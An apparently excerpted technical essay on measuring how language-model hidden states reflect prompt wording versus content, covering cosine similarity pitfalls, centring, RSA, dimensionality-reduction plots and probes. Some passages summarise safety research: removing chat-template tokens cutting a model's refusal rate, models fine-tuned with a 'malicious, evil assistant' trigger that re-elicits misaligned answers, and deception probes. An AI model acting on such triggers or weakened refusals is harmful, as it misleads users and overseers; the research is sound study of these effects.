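First tokens can have similar hidden states even when the words differ. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured cosine similarity in several older language models. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens at the start of a text had a mean similarity above 0.99, while tokens elsewhere averaged 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa. RoBERTa is bidirectional, so this problem isn't limited to left-to-right models.

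Another option is mean pooling, which averages the states of all tokens but dilutes short sections. The goal in the kitchen example is three words out of nearly 90 words of content, so changing it directly affects only a small part of the average. In a left-to-right model, changing the goal in P1, where it comes near the start, can alter almost every later state. In P0, the list of actions comes before the goal, so its states stay the same. The average could therefore move further in P1 even if the model uses the goal equally well in both prompts.

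The hidden state at the last token may reflect what the model is about to do more than what it has read, even though that token follows everything else in the prompt. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states in chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed template tokens that follow it.

They first averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused, and for harmless requests that it answered. These two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the distance between them doesn't show which one the model encodes. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They measured whether each exception's state *h* was closer to one group's average or the other's:

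$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

At the last token of the request, the exceptions were on average closer to the group with the same harmfulness. At the last template token, they were closer to the group that got the same response. Both patterns appeared in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, although in Llama 2 the grouping by response appeared only in later layers. Checking only one position would have missed one of the patterns.

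Zhao and colleagues also found that removing the template tokens lowered Llama 3's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96 to 58.9 percent. These tokens contain no information about the request, so the model's output depended on the prompt's format.

The choice of layer can also affect the comparison. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that at least one intermediate layer beat the final layer on nearly every task in a benchmark of text representations, by 2 to 16 percent on average. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises work on multilingual models in which the first and last layers seemed more tied to a particular language and the middle layers more to concepts. By analogy, hidden states for different wordings of a task might be most similar in the middle layers, but this pattern may not carry over from changes of language to changes of delimiter. It is safer to report results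 for every layer, or to choose one using separate data.

### Intra- and inter-formulation similarity

Aissi and colleagues use two averages. Let $z_i^x$ be the hidden state for content *x* in formulation $P_i$, with *N* different contents. Intra-formulation similarity compares different contents in one formulation:

$$\text{Intra}(P_i) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{x \neq y} \cos(z_i^x, z_i^y)$$

Inter-formulation similarity compares the same content in two formulations:

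$$\text{Inter}(P_i, P_j) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \cos(z_i^x, z_j^x)$$

They report these results in TWC-Medium:

| Model | Similarity | Untrained | Trained on P0 | Trained on P0 to P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | Intra | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Flan-T5 78M | Inter | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.371 |
| Flan-T5 780M | Intra | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Flan-T5 780M | Inter | 0.469 | 0.458 | 0.470 |
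| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Intra | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Inter | 0.552 | 0.539 | 0.501 |

Aissi and colleagues conclude that the models "capture more about the prompt formulation than about the content". They describe the inter scores as consistently below 0.5, a cut-off with no special meaning, but all three of GPT-Neo's inter scores are above it.

The more serious problem is that the scores barely change when training changes the agents' behaviour. After training on P0 alone, the 78M model's success differed strongly between formulations. Training on all four removed any significant difference, but the inter score fell slightly, from 0.382 to 0.371, when less reliance on wording should have raised it. The drop is also well within the reported spread of about 0.02. The model had high intra and low inter scores both with and without prompt overfitting, so for this model the scores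 don't show whether success relies on the wording.

The scores for individual pairs are also puzzling. In the untrained 78M model, P0 had a similarity of 0.384 with P1 (reordered), 0.319 with P2 (tags) and 0.427 with P3 (running prose). P2 was the least similar to P0, even though it keeps P0's sentences and their order. This conflicts with the saliency maps, which were similar for P0 and P2 in the same model. The inter scores in the table average only these three pairs and leave out comparisons such as P1 with P2. The breakdown for the 780M model is unreliable because its values after training on P0 match the 78M model's to the third decimal place, probably by mistake.

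High intra scores may also partly reflect how similar the contents were. Aissi and colleagues took the contents from games played by the agent trained on P0, and two successive states of a game can differ by a single moved object. Even a model whose hidden states depend strongly on content could produce similar hidden states for such prompts.

Larger differences in content are easier to detect in hidden states. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave several language models 5,000 exam questions on mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities, then 5,000 more on the same subjects from other datasets with different prompt styles. They calculated how widely the numbers in the last token's hidden state varied at each layer. In the left-to-right models, this measure separated the questions by subject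 across both sources, and fine-tuning left the separation largely unchanged.

This comparison reduces each hidden state to one number per layer, and law questions differ from mathematics questions in vocabulary as well as subject. It is therefore weak evidence that the models ignore wording. But it suggests that neither wording nor content always dominates. The result depends on how much each varies in the test set.

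### The same scores with all of the content preserved

A simple calculation shows how little the intra and inter scores reveal about content. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every hidden state has length 1 and is the sum of three parts:

$$z_i^x = m + f_i + c_x$$

Here $m$ is shared by all prompts, $f_i$ depends only on the formulation, and $c_x$ depends only on the content. The three parts are orthogonal to one another, as are the $f_i$ for different formulations and the $c_x$ for different contents.

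Two prompts in the same formulation share *m* and $f_i$, so their cosine similarity is $\lVert m \rVert^2 + \lVert f \rVert^2$. Two prompts with the same content share *m* and $c_x$, so theirs is $\lVert m \rVert^2 + \lVert c \rVert^2$. The three squared lengths add up to 1. The untrained 78M model's scores of 0.992 and 0.376 then determine all three:

$$\lVert c \rVert^2 = 1 - 0.992 = 0.008, \quad \lVert f \rVert^2 = 1 - 0.376 = 0.624, \quad \lVert m \rVert^2 = 0.368$$

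The wording accounts for 62.4 percent of the squared length, the shared part for 36.8 percent and content for only 0.8 percent. Projecting a state onto the direction of $c_x$ still perfectly identifies whether the prompt has content *x*, because the result is about 0.089 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the wording. A later layer could compute the same projection and multiply it by ten, so the output could depend entirely on content despite its small share of the squared length.

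The same two scores also fit a model that stores content differently in each formulation, with the part of the hidden state for a given content under P0 at right angles to the part for that content under P2. The shares are then 37.6 percent shared, 61.6 percent formulation and 0.8 percent content. The content can still be read within each formulation, but a method that reads it under P0 would not work under P2.

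Subtracting each formulation's mean state separates the two cases. For each formulation, the researcher averages the states over all contents, then subtracts that average from every state. This removes *m* and $f_i$ and leaves only how each content differs from the average. With 100 contents, the similarities would be:

| Pairs compared | Same code for content: raw | Same code: centred | Separate codes for content: raw | Separate codes: centred |
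|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different content, same formulation | 0.992 | −0.01 | 0.992 | −0.01 |
| Same content, different formulations | 0.376 | 1 | 0.376 | 0 |
| Different content, different formulations | 0.368 | −0.01 | 0.376 | 0 |

After centring, the inter score is 1 if the model uses the same code across formulations and 0 if it uses separate ones. The bottom row is useful even without centring, because prompts that match in content should be more similar than prompts that match in neither content nor wording. Aissi and colleagues don't report that comparison, so their inter scores have no baseline.

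The centred intra score is useless, however. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that if *K* vectors have equal lengths after centring, their average pairwise cosine is always −1/(*K* − 1). With 100 contents this is about −0.01, whatever the model learned. Abrahao withdraws some earlier claims that relied on such averages. The centred inter score doesn't have this problem because it compares vectors from two separately centred sets. Both sets must cover the same contents, or centring will remove some differences in content along with the wording.

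Abrahao instead splits the total variance of the hidden states into shares. Across 14 models, broad categories of next word accounted for only 4 to 12 percent of the variance, except in one unusual model, where they accounted for 28 percent. But about 40 percent of the models' prediction loss came from choosing the category, and roughly 60 percent came from choosing a word within it. The share of variance was therefore a poor guide to how much the categories mattered for prediction.

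The researcher could split the variance in the prompts' hidden states into variance between wordings, variance between contents, and a remainder for content that the model encodes differently in each wording. This would keep the effects of wording from obscuring those of content, but it wouldn't show which part the model uses.

### Shared offsets and dominant dimensions

Real hidden states often have a large shared part, like *m* in the example. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) explains that cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so a large shared part makes even very different vectors look alike. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages GPT-2's hidden states for each word. At the last layer, the centre of these averages is 379 units from the origin, and the typical word's average is about 0.3 times that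 distance from the centre. If the words' deviations were at right angles to the centre and to each other, two unrelated words would have a cosine similarity of 1 / (1 + 0.3²), or about 0.92.

Sometimes the offset lies almost entirely in a few dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine similarity into one term per dimension, $u_i v_i / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 dimensions accounted for 97 percent of the average similarity. In two layers of XLNet, another older model with 768 dimensions, one dimension accounted for more than 99 percent.

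In XLNet's final layer, the dominant dimension had a mean value of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Its square is about 70 times the sum of the other 767 dimensions' squares. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed that dimension, the new similarities between tokens explained less than 3 percent of the variation in the original ones. The similarities computed from the full vectors therefore gave almost no information about which tokens were similar in the other dimensions.

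They also set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominated the cosine barely affected the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT. This is direct evidence that a cosine score can mostly reflect dimensions the model hardly uses.

The dominant dimensions responded especially strongly to full stops and the first position in the text. Prompt formulations differ in punctuation and in what comes first, so a few such dimensions could make two formulations look far apart. They could also hide a real difference if their values were large and nearly the same in both. Aissi and colleagues report no check for this, so dominant dimensions may have affected their scores.

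Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the hidden states by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This made the similarities match human judgements of word similarity better in nearly every layer. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also varied greatly. After standardising, the final layers often matched human judgements as well as the middle ones did, which suggests that some apparent differences between layers come from the similarity measure.

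*Ablating Archetypes* objects that dividing by the standard deviation gives special importance to the hidden state's individual coordinates, which it considers arbitrary. However, trained models have a few extreme dimensions, which suggests that their coordinates aren't completely interchangeable. Another remedy is to compare the ranks of the dimensions instead of their values, which also reduced the influence of extreme values. If the conclusion changes between these methods, the similarity scores are too fragile to support it.

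### Representational similarity analysis

Intra and inter scores reduce many comparisons to two averages, whereas representational similarity analysis (RSA) keeps them all and measures how well each of several hypotheses explains the pattern. *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019) describes RSA's original use for comparing models with brains. The researcher builds one table of the similarity between the brain's responses to each pair of stimuli, builds another for the model's states, and correlates the two. Both tables have one row and one column per stimulus, so the researcher does not need to match neurons to model dimensions.

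A table can also come from a hypothesis. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) gives the example of a table that marks which pairs of stimuli are both animate or both inanimate. To test for wording and content, the researcher would run several contents in several formulations and build two reference tables. The formulation table has a 1 wherever two prompts share a formulation and a 0 elsewhere, and the content table does the same for content. Each pair appears twice in a table, so the researcher uses only the entries above the diagonal, as *From Associations to Activations* (2026) does when comparing language models' hidden states with the word associations the models produce.

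Take two contents, *x* and *y*, in P0 and P2, and use the similarities from the illustration in which both formulations share a code for content:

| Pair | Hidden-state similarity | Same formulation | Same content |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* in P0, *y* in P0 | 0.992 | 1 | 0 |
| *x* in P2, *y* in P2 | 0.992 | 1 | 0 |
| *x* in P0, *x* in P2 | 0.376 | 0 | 1 |
| *y* in P0, *y* in P2 | 0.376 | 0 | 1 |
| *x* in P0, *y* in P2 | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |
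| *y* in P0, *x* in P2 | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden states correlate almost perfectly with the formulation table (1.00) and negatively with the content table (−0.49), even though the content is fully readable from them. The negative correlation arises because two different prompts with the same content must have different formulations, which makes their hidden states less similar. Comparing the hidden states with each table separately would therefore be misleading.

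The solution is to fit both tables at once. Here the fit is exact:

$$\text{similarity} = 0.368 + 0.624 \times \text{same formulation} + 0.008 \times \text{same content}$$

The coefficients are the shares from the decomposition. If the model used a separate code for content in each wording, the content coefficient would be 0. Subtracting each wording's mean before building the table also works, and raises the correlation with content from −0.49 to 1.

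On real data, the researcher would need to check that a small content coefficient isn't due to chance. Each prompt appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. The researcher can instead shuffle the content labels within each formulation many times and count how often the shuffled labels give a coefficient at least as large.

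The content table can also contain degrees of similarity. Two kitchens could score higher if they share more objects, or if the same action is best in both. The second score is closer to what matters for success, because an agent could represent every object in the room and still fail to group situations by the best action.

*Blackbox meets blackbox* also uses RSA to compare a model with itself while changing only the amount of preceding text. A researcher can vary the wording instead, building one table of similarities between contents under P0 and another under P2, then correlating the two tables. A high correlation means that both formulations preserve the same relations between contents, for example that two kitchens are more alike than either is to a third. The states may still point in different directions, so later layers might be able to use one set and not the other.

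### A case where similarity predicted behaviour

Hidden-state similarity can still be informative about how a model reacts to wording. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied models that misbehave only under certain prompts, a form of conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on bad advice and placed the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. This technique, inoculation prompting, is meant to tie the bad behaviour to the instruction, so that the behaviour doesn't appear when the instruction is absent.

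With no instruction, only 1.2 percent of the 7B models' answers to general questions were misaligned, averaged over five training datasets. The rate rose to 48.1 percent when the models were given the training instruction. Kwon and colleagues then tried to predict which of 18 instructions would bring the misaligned behaviour back. The instructions included "You give risky advice", "You write secure code" and "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless assistant".

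For each instruction, they took the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, and measured its cosine similarity to the mean state for the training examples. They averaged this over one set of questions and measured misbehaviour on another. As a comparison, they used a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar each instruction was to the training instruction. They also repeated the experiment with models trained to write in capitals, using the instruction "You always capitalize your responses". These are the rank correlations with how often the behaviour returned:

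| Behaviour | Model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably failed for capitals because "Do not write in uppercase" resembles the training instruction but asks for the opposite, while "Write like an emergency alert system" shares few words with that instruction but suggests capitals.

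The comparison somewhat favours hidden states, because Kwon and colleagues calculated the correlation at every layer and selected the layer where it was highest, whereas text similarity involved no such choice. A figure caption mentions a held-out set of instructions, but the description of the method doesn't explain how they kept it separate. With 18 instructions, choosing the best of many layers could noticeably raise the correlation. This choice is less likely to explain the gap for capitals, which is more than one point.

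Similarity might work here and not for the tidying agents because the two studies made different comparisons. Kwon and colleagues ranked different prompts within the same model by their closeness to its training context. A shared offset raises all of these similarities, so it may leave their order intact. Aissi and colleagues compared averages between models with different training, and the large parts of the vectors that stayed the same could hide a small change that mattered.

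A researcher could run a similar test on the tidying agents by writing about 20 new formulations for the agent trained on P0 and checking whether those with hidden states closest to the mean P0 state have the highest success rates. The three unfamiliar formulations, P1 to P3, are too few, because three items fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The limited evidence so far doesn't look promising. Aissi and colleagues mention a drop of more than 30 percent from P0 to P3 in TWC-Medium, even though P3 was the formulation closest to P0 in the trained 78M model, with a similarity of 0.448. They don't name the model that showed the drop.

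Zhao and colleagues found that states at the end of the prompt group by what the model is about to do. Kwon and colleagues measured their states at the same position, and for capitals they selected layers near the output. Even if the similarity correlates strongly with the behaviour, it may therefore reflect only that the model is already set to write in capitals, without showing what in the prompt led to this. Kwon and colleagues describe their results as correlational and say they don't establish that the similarity causes the behaviour to return.

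## Plotting hidden states in two dimensions

A hidden state has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. To look at many states at once, researchers use a projection, which gives each state a position on a flat plot. If similar states land near each other, a reader can see groups that an average similarity score would hide. When Aissi and colleagues plotted their agents' hidden states, each prompt formulation formed its own cluster. Such clusters can appear even when the states preserve all of the content, so they are weaker evidence that the model relies on wording than they seem.

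### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. A PCA plot shows each state's position along the first two directions. No other linear map to two dimensions keeps more of the variance.

The first two principal components often capture little of the variance. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) plots 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had converted into 768-dimensional vectors. The first two components accounted for only 6.6 percent of the variance, and the plot showed no clear structure.

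Projecting hidden states onto two principal components can't increase the distance between them, so points that are separated in a PCA plot are at least that far apart in the original space. Overlap is less informative, because overlapping points may be far apart along the third component.

A PCA plot can keep a high share of the variance without showing the content. In the illustration from the previous section, each hidden state is the sum of a shared part, a formulation part and a small content part. With four formulations and 100 contents, differences between formulations make up about 98 percent of the variance, split equally between three components. A two-dimensional plot shows two of these components, so it would keep about two thirds of the variance, but all 100 contents in a formulation would land on the same point.

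### UMAP and t-SNE

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, take a different approach, which tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close rather than preserve variance. UMAP has four steps:

1. Find the *k* nearest neighbours of each state $x_i$.
2. Give the link from $x_i$ to each neighbour $x_j$ a weight based on their distance $d_{ij}$:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\, d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

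3. Combine the weights in the two directions, *a* and *b*, into a single weight *a* + *b* − *ab*. For example, 0.5 one way and 0.2 the other gives 0.6.
4. Place the points on the plot, then repeatedly pull linked points together and push each point away from randomly chosen others, in smaller and smaller steps.

In the second step, $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The algorithm chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each state so that its weights add up to $\log_2 k$. If $k$ is 4 and the neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, which add up to 2. Distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 give the same weights, and so do 101, 102, 103 and 104. UMAP therefore discards most of the information about how spread out a group is.

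t-SNE, an older method, also adjusts the scale for each point. It turns distances into probabilities:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_j - x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_k - x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

A setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point, determines $\sigma_i$. t-SNE averages the probabilities in the two directions between each pair of points, then moves the points on the plot until probabilities computed from their plotted distances match these averages as closely as possible. The curve it uses for plotted distances falls off more slowly than the one for the original distances, which keeps points from crowding together. According to de Bodt and colleagues, the main practical difference between t-SNE and UMAP is that UMAP pulls points together more strongly, which makes its clusters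 more compact.

The three methods preserve different things:

| Method | Distances | Cluster size | Gaps | Neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Fairly well, if two components hold most of the variance | Only along the two directions shown | Visible gaps are real, but others may be hidden | Often lost |
| t-SNE | Poorly | Poorly | Clear groups usually stay apart, but the width of a gap means little | Best of the three, though many neighbours are lost |
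| UMAP | Poorly | Poorly | Much as in t-SNE, with tighter groups | Better than PCA, usually below t-SNE |

### The islands in the tidying agents

Aissi and colleagues wrote 100 game states from TWC-Medium in each of four prompt formulations, P0 to P3, and used UMAP to plot the hidden states of GPT-Neo 1.3B. In the untrained model, the hidden states formed one group for each formulation, with no overlap. The groups remained separate after training on P0 and after training on all four formulations. Plots of Flan-T5 780M in the same game and Flan-T5 78M in BabyAI-Text showed similar groups. Aissi and colleagues say the plots support their view that the models capture formulation more than content.

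The plots are not independent support, because they largely repeat the cosine scores. For two vectors of the same length, the cosine similarity determines the distance:

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2\,\lVert u \rVert^2\,(1 - \cos(u, v))$$

If every state has length 10, the untrained GPT-Neo's similarity of 0.995 between different contents in one formulation corresponds to an average squared distance of 1. Its similarity of 0.552 between copies of one content in two formulations corresponds to about 90. With such distances, any method that keeps neighbours together would probably plot each formulation as a separate island.

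The illustration with Flan-T5 78M's scores shows how this can happen even when the states fully encode the content. At length 10, the squared distance is 1.6 between states with different content in the same formulation, and 124.8 between states with the same content in different formulations. Each state has 99 others in its own formulation, all at 1.6. If UMAP uses 15 neighbours, all 15 share the state's formulation, so no link connects one formulation to another. The attraction then acts only within formulations, while the repulsion pushes different formulations apart.

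The distances after subtracting each formulation's mean state depend on whether the model uses the same code for content in every formulation:

| Pair | Same code, before centring | Same code, after centring | Separate codes, after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different content, same formulation | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Same content, different formulations | 124.8 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Different content, different formulations | 126.4 | 1.6 | 1.58 |

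If the model encodes content the same way under every wording, then after centring, each state's nearest neighbours are the three other states with the same content, and a new plot would group the prompts by content. If it encodes content differently under each wording, the centred states are all about equally far apart, and prompts with the same content don't group together. Aissi and colleagues don't report plots after centring, so the islands are consistent with both cases.

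Like the similarity scores, islands don't reliably indicate prompt overfitting. They remained after GPT-Neo was trained on all four formulations, even though its success rates in TWC-Medium did not differ significantly between those wordings. It won 66 percent of its games under the held-out P4, which also did not differ significantly from its results on the familiar wordings (p = 0.99).

Aissi and colleagues also suggest that the clustering is more pronounced in BabyAI-Text, and this may explain why a later fix worked less well there. A UMAP plot is poor evidence for this comparison because the width of the gaps between clusters depends on the settings and the layout as well as the data. Aissi and colleagues don't give their UMAP settings or say which layer and token they plotted.

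### How much such plots distort

Groups in a t-SNE plot can look much more separate than they are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. The constant multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for $P_{j|i}$ by the same factor, which cancels.

Suppose the squared distance between points is 1 within a group and 9 between groups. Adding 1,000 to both makes them 1,001 and 1,009, so distance barely distinguishes the groups. Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means almost none. The addition lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.004, but t-SNE produces the same plot before and after.

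They showed this with real data on 2,638 cells. An "impostor" dataset with far weaker clusters produced almost the same plot as the real data. The impostor kept the order of every point's neighbours, so its groups did exist but were much weaker than they looked.

t-SNE is very unstable when points are almost equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and changed the distances by about 1 percent or less. Different changes produced strikingly different plots. Centred hidden states with separate codes for content would also be almost equally far apart, so any pattern in their plot could come from tiny differences in distance.

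t-SNE also hides outliers. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. Similarly, if one kitchen produced a very unusual hidden state, t-SNE might place it inside the island for its formulation.

These proofs apply only to t-SNE. In preliminary experiments with UMAP, Bergam and colleagues also found that the impostor looked much like the original and that nearly equidistant points gave unstable plots.

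For the tidying agents, the formulations are far apart in the full space, at least by cosine score. The main problem is probably that UMAP can show little else, not that it exaggerates the separation.

Other distortions matter more for the arrangement of points inside an island. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compares each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in gene-expression data with its 30 nearest neighbours in t-SNE and UMAP plots. The Jaccard distance between the two sets, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share nothing, averaged more than 0.7. At 0.7, the sets share about 14 of the 30 neighbours. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that in many cases no method can preserve all neighbourhoods in a fixed number of dimensions.

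Chari and Pachter also tested whether plots correctly show how well two groups mix, which is similar to asking whether hidden states from different formulations mix. They used cells from mouse embryos that had grown inside or outside the uterus. With one way of processing the data, the two groups were well mixed in the full space but looked less mixed in the plot. With another, some populations were completely unmixed in the full space but looked well mixed in the plot. A plot in which formulations overlap, such as the one Aissi and colleagues show after contrastive regularisation, therefore needs checking as much as one in which they form separate clusters.

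### The case for using them anyway

Chari and Pachter conclude that these plots are counterproductive even for exploring data. To make the point, they built a method that arranges any dataset in the shape of an elephant. Its plots scored as well as or better than those from t-SNE and UMAP on two measures of quality.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced this result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They instead checked whether a cell's neighbours in the plot were of the same type. They were more than 90 percent of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62 percent for PCA and the elephant. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured some methods, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion.

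Lause and colleagues also found that the plots kept fewer than 40 percent of each cell's exact nearest neighbours, which fits with Chari and Pachter's measurements. Large groups can survive while most of the detail within them is lost, so a reader of the tidying agents' plots can reasonably trust that there are four groups, but can't rely on the plots to show which kitchens are closest within a group.

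The defenders also have mathematical support. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that t-SNE can recover clusters that are well separated in the original data. This is consistent with the work of Bergam and colleagues, because data without strong clusters can also produce a clear plot.

De Bodt and colleagues, who include UMAP's co-inventor Leland McInnes, compare the plots to microscopes and give examples of unexpected discoveries, such as clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. But they also say that researchers should not base "definitive scientific statements about the data" on a plot, and Lause and colleagues want any finding confirmed in the full space. By that standard, the islands are a good reason to investigate how the agents encode wording, but they are not enough to draw a conclusion.

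### Checking a plot

A researcher who finds islands can run five checks:

1. **Colour the same plot by content as well as formulation.** A hundred colours would be unreadable, so the researcher can colour by the best action, or draw lines between the four copies of a few contents. If each island has the same internal arrangement, the model may encode content similarly in all of them.
2. **Vary the random seed and the number of neighbours.** UMAP uses random sampling, so its plots differ between runs. McInnes and colleagues show that low neighbour counts can produce false structure from random points. In the illustration, each state has to have at least 100 neighbours before any link reaches another formulation, so trying 5, 15 and 50 would give islands every time. Stable islands are therefore not evidence that content is missing.
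3. **Subtract each formulation's mean and plot again.** If copies of the same content still don't meet, the model may use separate codes, or the content may be too faint to find among other differences.
4. **Shuffle the labels.** The researcher counts how many of each state's nearest neighbours in the full space share its formulation, then repeats the count with shuffled labels. With four formulations of 100 states, about 25 percent would match by chance. For content, the researcher counts how many of the three nearest neighbours are copies, before and after centring, and shuffles the content labels within each formulation. Only about 0.75 percent would match by chance, so even a modest share of copies could be strong evidence of a common code.
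5. **Report how many neighbours the plot keeps.** De Bodt and colleagues use the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the full space that are still among its ten nearest on the plot. If this is 0.3, seven out of ten have changed, and the positions within an island deserve little trust. Software described in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* can also mark where a plot has torn neighbours apart or pushed distant points together.

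## Testing whether encoded information is used

Similarity scores and plots can miss content that makes up only a small part of the hidden states. A probe can often find it, because it is trained to find a direction that separates hidden states by their content. But a model may not use the information a probe detects, as Elazar and colleagues found with phrase boundaries in BERT. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the hidden states and check whether the output changes.

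### What a probe's accuracy shows

The most common probe is a logistic regression. For a yes-or-no property, it turns a hidden state *h* into a probability using a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researcher keeps the language model fixed, fits *w* and *b* to hidden states with known labels, and measures accuracy on new ones. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state separates the two classes in the test data. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that low accuracy shows only that a linear probe can't recover the property at the chosen point in the model.

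A probe can also test whether the model encodes a property of the game state in the same way under two prompt formulations. The researcher fits the probe to hidden states from the labelled formulation (P0), then tests it on hidden states from the tagged formulation (P2), using different game states. If the probe still predicts the property, the model encodes it at least partly in the same way under both formulations.

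If a probe trained under P0 fails under P2, the two wordings may encode the answer differently, or the new wording may have shifted all the hidden states in the same direction. Suppose that $w \cdot h + b$ is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no" under P0, but +6 and +4 under P2. The probe then classifies every P2 prompt as "yes" and gets half of them right. Refitting only *b* fixes this, because the probe's direction still separates the two classes perfectly.

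If the P0 probe still fails after that, the researcher can fit a new probe to P2 states. If the new probe works, the P2 states still encode the content, but in a different way. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting results for both a fixed direction and refitted probes before concluding that a model's representations have changed. The same advice applies to comparisons before and after fine-tuning.

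### Controls for probes

A powerful probe can get high accuracy by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this, which gives the same probe an equivalent task with random labels. For a probe that reads parts of speech, *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) assigns each word one of 17 arbitrary labels, the same number as there are parts of speech. "Mug" might get label 4 wherever it appears, so the probe has to memorise the label of each word. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity:

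$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A probe that scores 95 percent on the real task and 90 percent on the random one has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that linear probes tend to be selective, unlike non-linear ones.

Some researchers criticise control tasks, which use accuracy on random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74.48 percent on a random-label task, but its accuracy dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends partly on the model's hidden states, not only on the probe's ability to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why a good probe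 should be bad at memorising, since people also learn words by memorising them.

Belinkov adds that it is less clear how to use control tasks for properties of whole sentences. The best action in a kitchen is a property of the whole prompt. If a researcher gives each kitchen a random label, no probe can predict the labels of new kitchens, so the control is trivial to beat. The control becomes useful if the same kitchens appear in training and testing under different wordings. A probe that learns random labels under P0 and gets them right under P2 must be recognising individual kitchens, and a probe for the best action could succeed the same way unless it is tested on new kitchens.

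Random labels also don't show whether a probe relies on a surface cue that correlates with the real labels. *Position* (2026) tested deception probes on prompts that asked the model to be openly sarcastic or to recite a deceptive line as an actor would, and the probes often flagged these harmless cases. For properties that distinguish two sets of texts, *Excess Separability* therefore recommends also comparing the probe with the best classifier anyone can build from the surface differences between the sets.

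### A probe for evaluation that detected formatting

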